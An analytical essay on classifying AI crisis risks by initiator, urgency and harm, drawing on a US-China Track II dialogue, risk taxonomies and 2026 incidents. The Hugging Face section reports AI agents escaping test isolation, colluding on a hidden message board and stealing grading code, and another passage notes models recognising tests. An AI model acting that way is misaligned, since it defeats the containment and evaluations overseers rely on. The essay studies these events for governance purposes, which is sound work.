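# Rating the risks of AI crises by initiator, urgency and harm

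## What is an AI crisis, and who proposed classifying its risks this way?

An AI crisis is a dangerous confrontation or emergency caused partly by the use or failure of an AI system. One example would be a border clash that starts because a military drone misidentifies a ship. Another would be a cyberattack in which criminals use an AI model to shut down a country's hospitals. Governments cannot prepare equally for every such event, so they need a way to sort the risks and decide which to tackle first.

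In November 2025, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, proposed classifying the risks of AI crises by initiator, urgency and potential harm. The initiator is whatever sets off the crisis: a government's decision, the intervention of a nonstate actor (such as a criminal group, a terrorist network or a company), or a flaw in the technology itself. Sun said existing rating systems "largely rely on subjective expert judgment" and wanted standardised methods that draw on data.

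The proposal takes up three sentences of Sun's contribution to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an article on the website of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Sun does not define his three categories, and he gives no scale for urgency or harm and no rule for combining them. He also does not say which data should replace the experts' judgement or which rating systems he has in mind.

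### The dialogue behind the proposal

The article is a written exchange among four members of an unofficial US-China dialogue. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote the opening piece. Sun replied to it, as did his colleague Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, and Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense. Kahl said at a Brookings event in January 2025 that he had led the American delegation for the past couple of years. The exchange probably dates from November 2025. Tsinghua posted Xiao's reply on 18 November, and Brookings announced the full article in a newsletter on 1 December, along with news of the dialogue's mid-November meeting in Dubai.

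Brookings and the Tsinghua center have run the dialogue since October 2019. It is a "Track II" dialogue, held among former officials and outside experts, while serving officials hold separate "Track I" talks. The two teams have met in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Xiao and Zhu acknowledge in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that progress was halting up to 2024. But the meetings continued. Brookings' *Our 2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists rounds in Munich and Dubai, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

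This format lets people propose an idea without committing anybody to it, which also means that Sun's proposal has no official standing. R. David Edelman, a longtime American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over the results, and that the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Brookings says the dialogue's results include parallel glossaries of AI terms and an agreement to emphasise human control over nuclear decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed a similar principle in November 2024, though the timing alone does not show that the scholars persuaded them.

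The group's more recent ideas have had a cooler reception, at least in public. In mid-September 2026, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the latest batch, which included a military hotline for AI incidents. That same month, however, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for notifying each other of AI incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online discussion in November, covered how they are moving forward with it. An official using that line will have to explain what kind of event has happened and how serious it is, which is what Sun's three sentences address.

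### How a crisis unfolds

Sun's proposal responds to Sisson's model of military crises between states, a narrower subject than AI crises in general. Sisson wants the United States and China to agree on rules that make such crises less likely ("governance") and on preparations that limit the damage when one happens ("preparedness"). Since the two countries cannot regulate everything at once, they first have to work out where crises come from and how they grow. She divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

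An invented case shows how the phases fit together. Country A patrols a disputed stretch of sea with a drone. The drone's AI software identifies ships and can jam the radar of any it classifies as hostile.

1. *Initiation.* Glare from the evening sun distorts the camera image, and the software classifies a supply ship from country B as a missile boat. Nobody in A has ordered anything. In Sisson's terms this is a technical failure. Had A's navy sent the drone to harass the ship, the source would have been a government's use of the system.
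2. *Action.* The drone jams the ship's radar. This is the first thing that B can observe.
3. *Effect.* The ship loses its radar in a crowded channel and strikes a ferry. Twelve passengers die. Sisson's list of possible effects also covers damage to infrastructure, to military capabilities and to the natural environment.
4. *Response.* B can confine itself to rescuing the passengers. It can also shoot down the drone, or retaliate somewhere else.

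The article gives too little attention to the step from initiation to action. Sisson notes that states observe both technical failures and government uses as actions by a military platform. A sensor fault and a deliberate order look the same to the captain of B's ship. Yet Sun wants to sort crises by initiator, which is the part of a crisis that the injured country is worst placed to see.

Now suppose that B's government retaliates by ordering an AI-run cyberattack on the station that controls A's drones, and A loses contact with every drone over the disputed area. B's order initiates a second crisis, with its own action and effect, and A has to choose a response while knowing even less than B did an hour earlier. Unlike the first crisis, which began with a technical flaw, this one began with a government's decision. Sisson worries that this can go on, because each time a country responds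 with another AI-enabled system, that system may fail too or provoke the other side further.

The second crisis may start without anyone giving an order. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who also takes part in the dialogue, has described a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity. In AsiaOne's account, the other side could mistake that response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened.

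According to the American experts' glossary from the dialogue (Brookings, 2024), an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" can arise in two ways. In the first, the design or failure of a military AI system produces a technological chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly, or at all. In the second, a government uses such a system when governments have little confidence about which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or about whether the other side's escalation is intentional. After the cyberattack, Countries A and B are close to the second situation.

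### What Sun adds, and what he leaves open

Sisson's model and the glossary recognise only two sources of a crisis, technical failures and government uses. Sun adds nonstate actors. If a criminal group had hijacked A's drone and jammed the ship's radar to extort money, the case would fit badly under either of Sisson's headings, although B would have seen the drone do the same thing. Kahl also mentions nonstate actors who might use AI to develop weapons, but he treats them as a separate subject for cooperation. Sun lists them with governments and faulty software, so a state that receives a hostile signal has three explanations to consider instead of two.

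Sisson had offered three ways of setting priorities and declined to pick one. Sun chooses the approach that starts from risk, calling it "a necessary starting point", but he names only urgency and potential harm as measures, not likelihood. He probably omits likelihood because, as he says earlier in the same reply, there is too little data on real failures of military AI, which makes probability "incalculable".

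The demand for data-driven ratings is harder to reconcile with that remark, because data too thin to support a probability may also be too thin to support a standardised rating of anything else. Sun comes closest to addressing this when he suggests logging AI errors by their nature and impact, and writing regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what people expected. But he offers this as a way to tell errors that engineers understand from errors that they do not, and he never connects the logs to the ratings.

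Sun writes that crises rarely stem only from one side's actions or from machine failure, and more often grow out of several parties misreading or provoking one another. If he is right, many crises will have no single initiator, which makes them hard to place in his own categories.

In the final reply of the exchange, Sisson accepted that her model leaves out both the technical detail and the politics. She explained that it is deductive, meaning that it reasons from general concepts to cases, whereas an inductive model generalises from past events. She had found much of the debate either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to yield any principles. The model's goal is "not to prove or to predict" but to be useful to people who want to prepare the ground for an agreement.

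This is a fair defence of a discussion aid, but it is in tension with what Sun asks for. Sisson says she wants to discourage descriptions of actual and imagined events so that the two sides will talk about concepts and values. A data-driven rating depends on a great many descriptions of events, all in the same format. Two delegations can draw up a list of categories by reasoning alone, but they need data to find out how often something happens or how much damage it does.

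### Civilian emergencies

The original proposal concerned armies, but the three kinds of initiator also apply outside the military. A government agency can order a reckless use of AI in a power grid, a terrorist group can use a model to help design a pathogen, and a hospital's software can fail by itself. In each case, someone has to ask who or what started the crisis, how bad it could get and how quickly to act.

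Sun has since moved in this direction himself. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, under the heading of non-military cooperation, he calls for "risk-tiering, classification, and assessment frameworks" that a wider range of countries could accept. His examples include loss of control over advanced AI systems, biological risks, deepfakes, and AI in the hands of terrorists and other nonstate actors. On military matters, he now advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share and not to rush into substantive talks. Non-military cooperation may therefore be a more promising place to try out his classification than the military field for which he first suggested it.

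The two fields overlap in any case. A blackout, for example, is a civilian emergency until a minister suspects that a foreign military caused it. In the same collection, Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack.

### Basic terms

Six terms recur in any discussion of rating such risks. The examples continue the case of the drone and the ferry.

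| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm | The jammed ship strikes the ferry |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm, but that someone or something stopped in time | An operator notices the wrong classification and recalls the drone before it jams the radar |
| Likelihood | The probability that an event happens within a stated period | A 2% chance of a fatal collision in the coming year |
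| Severity | How much harm an event does, or would do if it happened | Twelve deaths |
| Urgency | How much is lost by acting later rather than now | A fault in software that A will install on 500 drones next month is more urgent than the same fault in a prototype that is years from service |
| Ordinal scale | A scale whose levels are ordered but not evenly spaced | On a five-level scale of harm, level 2 means a few injuries and level 4 means hundreds of deaths |

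A likelihood means little unless the period it covers is stated. If the chance of a fatal collision is 2% each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%.

Sisson gives the common formula for risk as probability multiplied by seriousness. The multiplication makes sense when seriousness is a number of deaths or a sum of money, but not when it is a level on an ordinal scale from 1 to 5, because the levels only rank harms by seriousness. Level 4 in the table isn't necessarily twice as bad as level 2, and may be a thousand times as bad.

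## Who or what can start an AI crisis?

Sisson's lists supply most of the detail about governments and technical flaws that Sun leaves out. The missing detail about nonstate actors comes from a later exchange in the same US-China dialogue.

### Governments

Sisson lists four ways in which a government's use of military AI can start a crisis. The use can be intentional, or it can be accidental or unauthorised. In either case, it can disrupt a system (by corrupting, distorting, blocking or flooding it) or destroy it, whether by cyberattack or physical force. Countries A and B, from the case of the drone and the ferry, can illustrate all four.

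| | Disruption | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A's navy orders a drone to jam the radar of B's ship | A's government orders a cyberattack that wipes the computers of B's radar stations |
| Accidental or unauthorised | A drone operator jams the ship without orders from anyone | A crew on exercise fires an armed drone at a real ship by mistake |

An act is "intentional" here if the initiator meant to do it, whether or not they meant to cause a crisis. Sisson writes that a government may use a system provocatively "knowingly or unknowingly", so the navy that orders the jamming may consider it routine.

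"Accidental or unauthorised" covers two different situations. If the crew made a mistake, A has a training problem. If the operator disobeyed, A's government may not control its own forces, and B has more reason to worry about further incidents. Sisson doesn't define any of the four phrases. Kahl proposes that the two governments agree on definitions of all four and on a joint taxonomy of failures and incidents.

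Sun's label, "governmental decisions", is narrower than Sisson's "government uses". Nobody in A's government decided that the operator should jam the ship, but the operator is not a nonstate actor, and the drone worked as designed. Taken literally, then, Sun's classes exclude half of Sisson's list. The easy fix is to ask whose forces or officials used the system, whether or not anyone senior approved.

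### Technical flaws

For failures of the technology, Sisson has three types:

- *Identifiable error.* The drone's software has seen too few pictures of B's supply ships, and engineers can trace the wrong classification to that gap.
- *Unidentifiable error.* The software classifies the ship as hostile in perfect weather, and nobody can work out why.
- *Signal distortion.* The software is sound, but something in nature corrupts what it receives, such as evening glare or a solar storm that disturbs satellite navigation.

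Sun's error log suits what he calls comprehensible errors, such as faulty algorithms, poor data and disconnected sensors. He intends his regular reports on unexpected decisions for incomprehensible errors, because engineers can't sort an error by its nature if they don't know its nature. Such a report might record that a missile defence system failed to recognise an incoming threat.

Suppose A's engineers learn from such a report that a drone mistook a supply ship for a missile boat. They replay the flight with the glare removed from the images. If the software now identifies the ship correctly, an unexpected external factor caused the error; otherwise, the model's own limitations did. Sun hopes that systematic records will let people distinguish between these two causes.

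The plan misses an error when nobody expected a different result. If the operators also took the ship for a missile boat, there is no divergence to report. Whether an error is "incomprehensible" also depends on what engineers know at the time, so once someone explains it, it belongs in the other record.

A harder problem is that Sisson classes "malicious AI" as an unidentifiable error, along with ordinary software that nobody can explain. An AI agent that breaks out of a test to reach its goal has little in common with a camera blinded by glare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts on non-military AI, cites cases in which models have already crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. Engineers can find the glare problem by testing in more kinds of weather, but adding test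 conditions works less well on a model that can recognise a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, reports that it has become more common for models to recognise tests.

### Nonstate actors

In *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), Kyle Chan calls the extra harm that individuals, terrorist networks or criminal organisations can do with AI "malicious uplift". AI can increase the speed and scale of what they already do. For example, a gang that sends fraudulent emails can send far more of them and tailor each one to its victim. AI can also let these groups do things they could not do before because they lacked expert knowledge or the resources of a state. Chan's examples include attacks on banks and power companies, drones that find their own targets, and biological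 weapons, which concern him most. He writes that access to a leading model costs a few hundred dollars.

Qi Haotian replies to Chan that uplift alone is a poor guide to danger. He would also consider how fast the harm can spread, how hard it is to trace, whether the AI is working in a sensitive field such as biology, and how weak the relevant laws and policing are. Serious risks come from combinations of these factors. He thinks a biological design tool is most dangerous where laboratories have little oversight and materials cross borders easily. The same model in the same hands can therefore pose different risks in two countries.

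Chan describes what such groups could do but gives no cases or frequencies. The evidence varies widely by type of harm. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, though data on their frequency and severity remains limited. They also found that criminal groups actively use AI in cyber operations. They were much less sure about biological and chemical weapons, because it is difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hinder people.

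A nonstate actor can also set two states against each other. Chan gives the example of a group that attacks one country and makes the attack seem to come from another.

### What the sorting is for

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, their taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, hold that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. A classification can easily cover every disaster without teaching anyone anything. Their example is one that sorts disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

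Sun's classes are useful for choosing interventions. Governments can sign agreements, and they have territory, forces and trade to lose, so the threat of retaliation can restrain them. Kahl suggests, among other things, that the United States and China notify each other of drone-swarm exercises and promise to have a human authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between their forces.

Criminals and terrorists won't sign agreements, and a country can rarely retaliate against them with missiles, so the tools against them are policing and limits on access. Chan wants the two countries to agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, because otherwise a malicious group will pick whichever country's models have the loosest restrictions. He also wants them to share information about people who have tried to misuse models. But access limits may not work well. Zheng Lefeng, another participant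 in the exchange, points out that efforts to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists relied on strict control of critical materials, whereas AI models are cheap, easy to copy and already on sale.

Engineers have to find software faults by testing and then remove them, or design the system so that faults do little damage, because nobody can deter or arrest a fault. Kahl proposes that the two militaries compare how they test AI by exchanging documents about their processes, but not their code.

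Choosing the wrong class can therefore do harm. If B retaliates for what was really a fault in A's software, it punishes A without making A's next drone safer.

One can also match tools to risks without assigning each risk to a single class. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether a human or an AI caused it, and whether the causes form a straight chain or feed back on one another. The measures depend on the answers. For intentional harm, Chin lists identity checks on customers and stronger cybersecurity, and for unintentional harm, clearer accountability and analysis of why systems fail. This takes more work than picking one of three classes, but it allows several kinds of remedy for the same risk.

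### How three other schemes would sort the same risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing lists of AI risks and sorted their contents. The March 2026 edition of the repository, which researchers at MIT maintain with colleagues in Australia, holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Its causal taxonomy has three parts:

- *Entity*: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
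- *Intent*: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing*: does the risk occur before or after the system's deployment?

Each part also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The coders attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These percentages reflect what people write about and don't measure how often anything happens.

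Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. They include disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make their own choices. Sun's colleague Xiao cited these three categories in the same Brookings exchange, so the dialogue included an alternative to Sun's scheme.

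*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the split into misuse, accident and structural risk. Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse by people and accidents in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation and incentives that everybody faces.

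Applying each scheme's definitions to five cases gives the following results.

| Risk | Sun | Entity, intent, timing | Malicious use, malfunction, systemic | Misuse, accident, structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government orders an AI-run cyberattack on a rival's military | Government | Human, intentional, after deployment | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Criminals use an AI model to shut down hospitals | Nonstate actor | Human, intentional, after deployment | Malicious use | Misuse |
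| Glare makes a drone's software mistake a supply ship for a missile boat | Technical flaw | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Malfunction | Accident |
| A company rushes out a barely tested model, which then fails in hospitals | Nonstate actor or technical flaw | Human, unintentional, timing unclear | Malfunction | Accident with structural causes |
| An arms race leaves leaders with minutes to decide in a crisis | No clear place | Probably human, intent unclear, timing unclear | No clear place | Structural |

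Only Sun separates the government from the criminals. This distinction hardly matters to a company that wants to stop people abusing its model, since the same safeguards may block both. But it matters a great deal to a government that has just come under attack, because deterrence and diplomacy may work on one attacker and not the other. I consider this the main advantage of his classes over the better-known schemes.

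The two classes are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Bengio and colleagues report that "state-associated" attackers also use AI, and a hacker whom a government tolerates or occasionally pays could fit either class.

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework classifies risks in yet another way. According to the World Internet Conference, version 3.0, from September 2026, distinguishes endogenous, application and derivative risks, which are roughly those that arise in the technology itself, in its use, and as knock-on effects. A Chinese official who adopted Sun's classes would have to translate between the two systems.

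### Crises with no single initiator

The arms race in the last row of the table is the most serious challenge to Sun's scheme. Suppose that A and B each have half an hour to check a warning before they must respond. A buys AI systems that let it strike faster. B fears losing its forces before it can react, so it automates its response. A then does the same, leaving each side only three minutes. Glare fools a drone again, and this time nobody catches the mistake before missiles are launched.

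Under Sun's scheme, the initiator is a technical flaw. This is correct but incomplete, because the same flaw would have been harmless a few years earlier, when officers had 27 more minutes to look at the picture. No single party caused that change, and each government can say with some justification that it was only defending itself.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. Denying a terrorist access to a weapon, or making an engineer more careful, makes a particular harm less likely. But a structural risk stays about the same when one person behaves differently, because anyone in that person's job would face the same pressure. They cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first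 and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

AI can cause harm without malfunctioning or being part of a weapon. In another of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, AI helps one country track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival fears that it could lose its nuclear forces in a first strike, and so feels pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that it is not yet clear how plausible this is. They draw a parallel with Europe's railways, which some scholars think helped to bring about the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this mattered.

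The participants in the Brookings exchange know this problem well. Much of Xiao's reply to Sisson is about the "security dilemma", the political scientist John Herz's term for how states that seek their own security make others less secure. Sun warns of an arms race in military AI and recommends advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. But he discusses all this as a matter of political conditions, separately from the classes he wants to rank, so a ranking based on those classes could leave out one of the dangers that worry him most.

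The coding by Slattery and colleagues suggests that such risks are hard to classify by who caused them and whether they meant to. Among the risks under "competitive dynamics", where developers or states race each other, they coded 40% as intentional and 45% as unintentional. These risks make up only about 1% of the collection, so the exact shares don't mean much. But either label is defensible, because a race consists of deliberate steps towards a result that perhaps nobody wants.

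Critch and Russell show one way to close the gap. Their taxonomy is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether any unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, they classify the case as "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They later ask whether the creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended harm. Only cases of intended harm get a further question, whether the creators were acting for a state. The answer separates "state weaponization" from "criminal weaponization", much as Sun does.

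Each question has only two answers, so every case falls into a class. But the questions are about the AI's creator. Criminals who misuse an ordinary commercial model didn't create it, so they fit badly in a class meant for criminal creators. Sun's question about who set off the crisis is a better way to classify them.

### Where AI companies belong

Companies count as nonstate actors, but Chan's remedies are for people who want to do harm. AI developers usually don't want to, and they make the models to which Chan wants to limit access. Relatedly, Qi calls for looking beyond "a simple state-non-state divide" because companies, research groups and individual developers often sit between the governments that regulate AI and the people who use it.

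Carelessness can also start a crisis. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian after engineers had switched off its emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they did so partly because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. The case is hard to classify, because the label "technical flaw" would hide the engineers' decision and "nonstate intervention" would group them with terrorists.

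Readers of the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, which concerns existential risks, had the same difficulty. One commenter put negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, thought "accident" could cover it, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing for them. Critch and Russell give negligence its own class, "willful indifference", for creators who knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit.

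### What a defender can answer

Sun introduced the three classes with the words "for instance" and did not claim that the list was complete. Anyone who builds a standard on them can add more.

A defender of Sun's classes can also say that an arms race is not an initiator, because however dangerous the race becomes, something else still has to trigger a crisis. In the story of the three-minute warning the trigger was a flaw, and in the nuclear example it would be a leader who orders a strike. On this view, Sun's classes describe what triggered a crisis, and why the world had become so dangerous is a separate question.

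I think this works for an official who has to report an incident right away. It works less well for ranking risks in advance, which is what Sun wants the classes for. Such a ranking might list hundreds of minor triggers but omit the short decision time that makes them all dangerous.

A fourth class for risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries, as the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges. Commercial or military pressure contributes to many accidents, and two people could easily disagree about how much pressure should move a case from one class to another. It would be better to keep the three classes for the trigger and record the conditions separately. The drone case would then be recorded as "technical flaw", with a note that both sides had three minutes to respond.

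The simplest way to classify companies is to divide nonstate actors into those who intend harm and those who don't. Police work and access limits suit malicious actors, while regulation and legal liability suit careless ones. A contractor that runs a targeting system for an army would count as part of the government because it acts on the government's behalf.

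## What if the initiator is mixed or unknown?

Sun's three classes are easy to apply to invented cases, where the cause is known, but harder to apply to three real events from 2026. In each event, one class seems right at first, but another fits better as more facts come out.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, told the story for CNN on 18 September, and other outlets relayed the details:

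1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. The familiar format apparently made the analysis look conventional, writes Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.
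4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and military aircraft took off.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called everything off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN had four unnamed sources for the plan to intercept the ship, but fewer for the details. In the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources mention the boarding party, two mention the aircraft, and only one says the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders have to take the sources' word that the report was wrong.

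"Government" fits this case better than "technical flaw". The chatbot got the cargo wrong, but an analyst working for the US government trusted its answer, and officers then prepared an operation to board the ship that they fully intended to carry out. The "government" label also leads to a more useful response, which is to require someone to check AI-generated intelligence before anyone acts on it. An official who chose "technical flaw" would ask engineers to fix or replace the chatbot, but a better chatbot would still be wrong sometimes. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and Schuler relays CNN's finding that the US military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

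The analyst's lapse was probably not unusual. Defense One (2026) cites research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) is inconsistent about who misidentified the cargo, blaming the analyst in its summary and the chatbot in its main text.

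If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen American troops seize a Chinese merchant ship and would have correctly classed the event as a government's decision. The American explanation that a chatbot had misread a manifest would also have been true, but it would have sounded like an excuse.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, even though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them.

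A company that finds an intruder in its systems will usually suspect criminals, which would make the incident a nonstate intervention and a matter for the police. Once the company learns that the intruders were software that OpenAI was testing, "technical flaw" fits better, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). The response to a technical flaw is to look for the cause in the agents' training and to isolate future tests properly.

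But somebody at OpenAI decided how well to isolate the agents. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the state is right, the initiator was a careless company, and the remedies are regulation and legal liability. The case is partly about which label is correct, and it could last for years.

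The break-in also makes "intent" hard to record. Slattery and colleagues define intent by the pursuit of a goal. These agents had a goal, so a coder could reasonably enter "AI, intentional", even though no human intended any harm. Coders therefore have to state whose intent an entry describes.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A theft that large looks like organised crime, so the first label is "nonstate actor" and the first response is to call the police and try to freeze the money. The FBI then blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for a North Korean state hacking operation. If the FBI is right, the initiator was a government.

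The usual responses to a government are diplomacy, sanctions and the threat of retaliation. These work less well against North Korea because it has been under heavy sanctions for years and has little trade left to lose. Much of the response will look like the response to a gang, with investigators tracing the money and exchanges refusing to handle it.

The attack also had a technical side. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a Futurism report from November 2026. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that hijacking the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. "Technical flaw" would be a poor label for the whole event, because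 the thieves acted intentionally. The label would still be useful as a reminder that Binance should restrict what its AI tools can reach, which neither the police nor diplomats can do for it.

### Why attribution takes longer than a decision

Investigators of computer intrusions have faced this problem for decades. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) divides attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intruders got in, the operational level covers what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker it suggests, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Investigators can sometimes answer the tactical question from technical records within hours. Finding out who gave an order may require spies, defectors or intercepted messages, and the quality of the answer depends on the investigators' time and resources and on the attacker's skill.

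A skilled attacker can also plant false clues. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers. About two weeks later, unnamed American officials told The Washington Post that Russia was responsible. The US Justice Department charged Russian military officers in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack. Chan worries about this kind of deception and describes a group that disguises where its attack comes from.

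Attribution can be much quicker when investigators know the culprit's habits. In February 2025, the FBI took less than a week to blame North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. In the Binance case, it took weeks at most. Both times, the FBI could compare the theft with earlier ones by the same hackers.

Investigators of an AI agent's misbehaviour have far fewer earlier cases to draw on. They must also find out whether the agent deceived people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry of this kind to take weeks or months. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had six days in OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they published their findings on 26 August, the month after the attack. OpenAI cooperated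 with them, but an army would be unlikely to give a rival's investigators the same access to its drones.

Zheng, another contributor to the exchange with Chan, adds that AI weakens the methods police use to trace terrorists. Those methods rely on monitoring physical materials, financial flows and hierarchical networks, and someone who misuses a cheap AI model may need very little of any of these.

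Wartime decisions follow a different timetable. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that software helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or over 40 an hour. In the case of the Chinese ship, aircraft were in the air before anyone asked how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

### Two ways to be wrong

An official who must act before the investigators finish can mistake an accident for an attack and hit back at someone who meant no harm, or treat an attack as an accident and leave the attacker free to continue.

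Iran has made both kinds of mistake in cases unrelated to AI. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The opposite mistake happened at the Natanz nuclear plant, where the computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges while the equipment appeared to be running normally. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in June 2012 that the attackers hoped Iran's engineers would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. The failures began in 2008 and mystified the engineers. By 2010, the attacks had disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges.

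The cost of each mistake determines how sure an official should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the event was an attack. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which means treating an accident as an attack, and let *M* be the cost of a missed attack. Treating the event as an attack has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

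Country B must decide whether to retaliate after A's drone jammed the radar of B's ship and the ship struck the ferry. Suppose that retaliating over an accident would start fighting that kills 900 people on average, while ignoring a real attack would invite further attacks that kill 100. B should then retaliate only if it is more than 90% sure that A attacked on purpose (900 / 1,000). If B instead fears that ignoring a real attack would lead to a second strike that destroys its air defences and kills 8,100 people, the threshold drops to 10% (900 / 9,000). B would then retaliate even if it thought the event was most likely an accident.

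These numbers are invented, and a real government would have to guess its own. But the calculation shows how a frightened government can rationally act on weak evidence. It also suggests that reducing the damage a surprise attack can do, for example by protecting air defences, makes governments more willing to wait for the investigators.

Waiting is even easier if there is something useful to do in the meantime. A company can block an intruder without knowing who sent it, and B can move its ships out of the drone's range. In the case of the Chinese ship, the useful step was to read the report again. These measures have little downside under either explanation, but the formula leaves them out because it offers only two choices.

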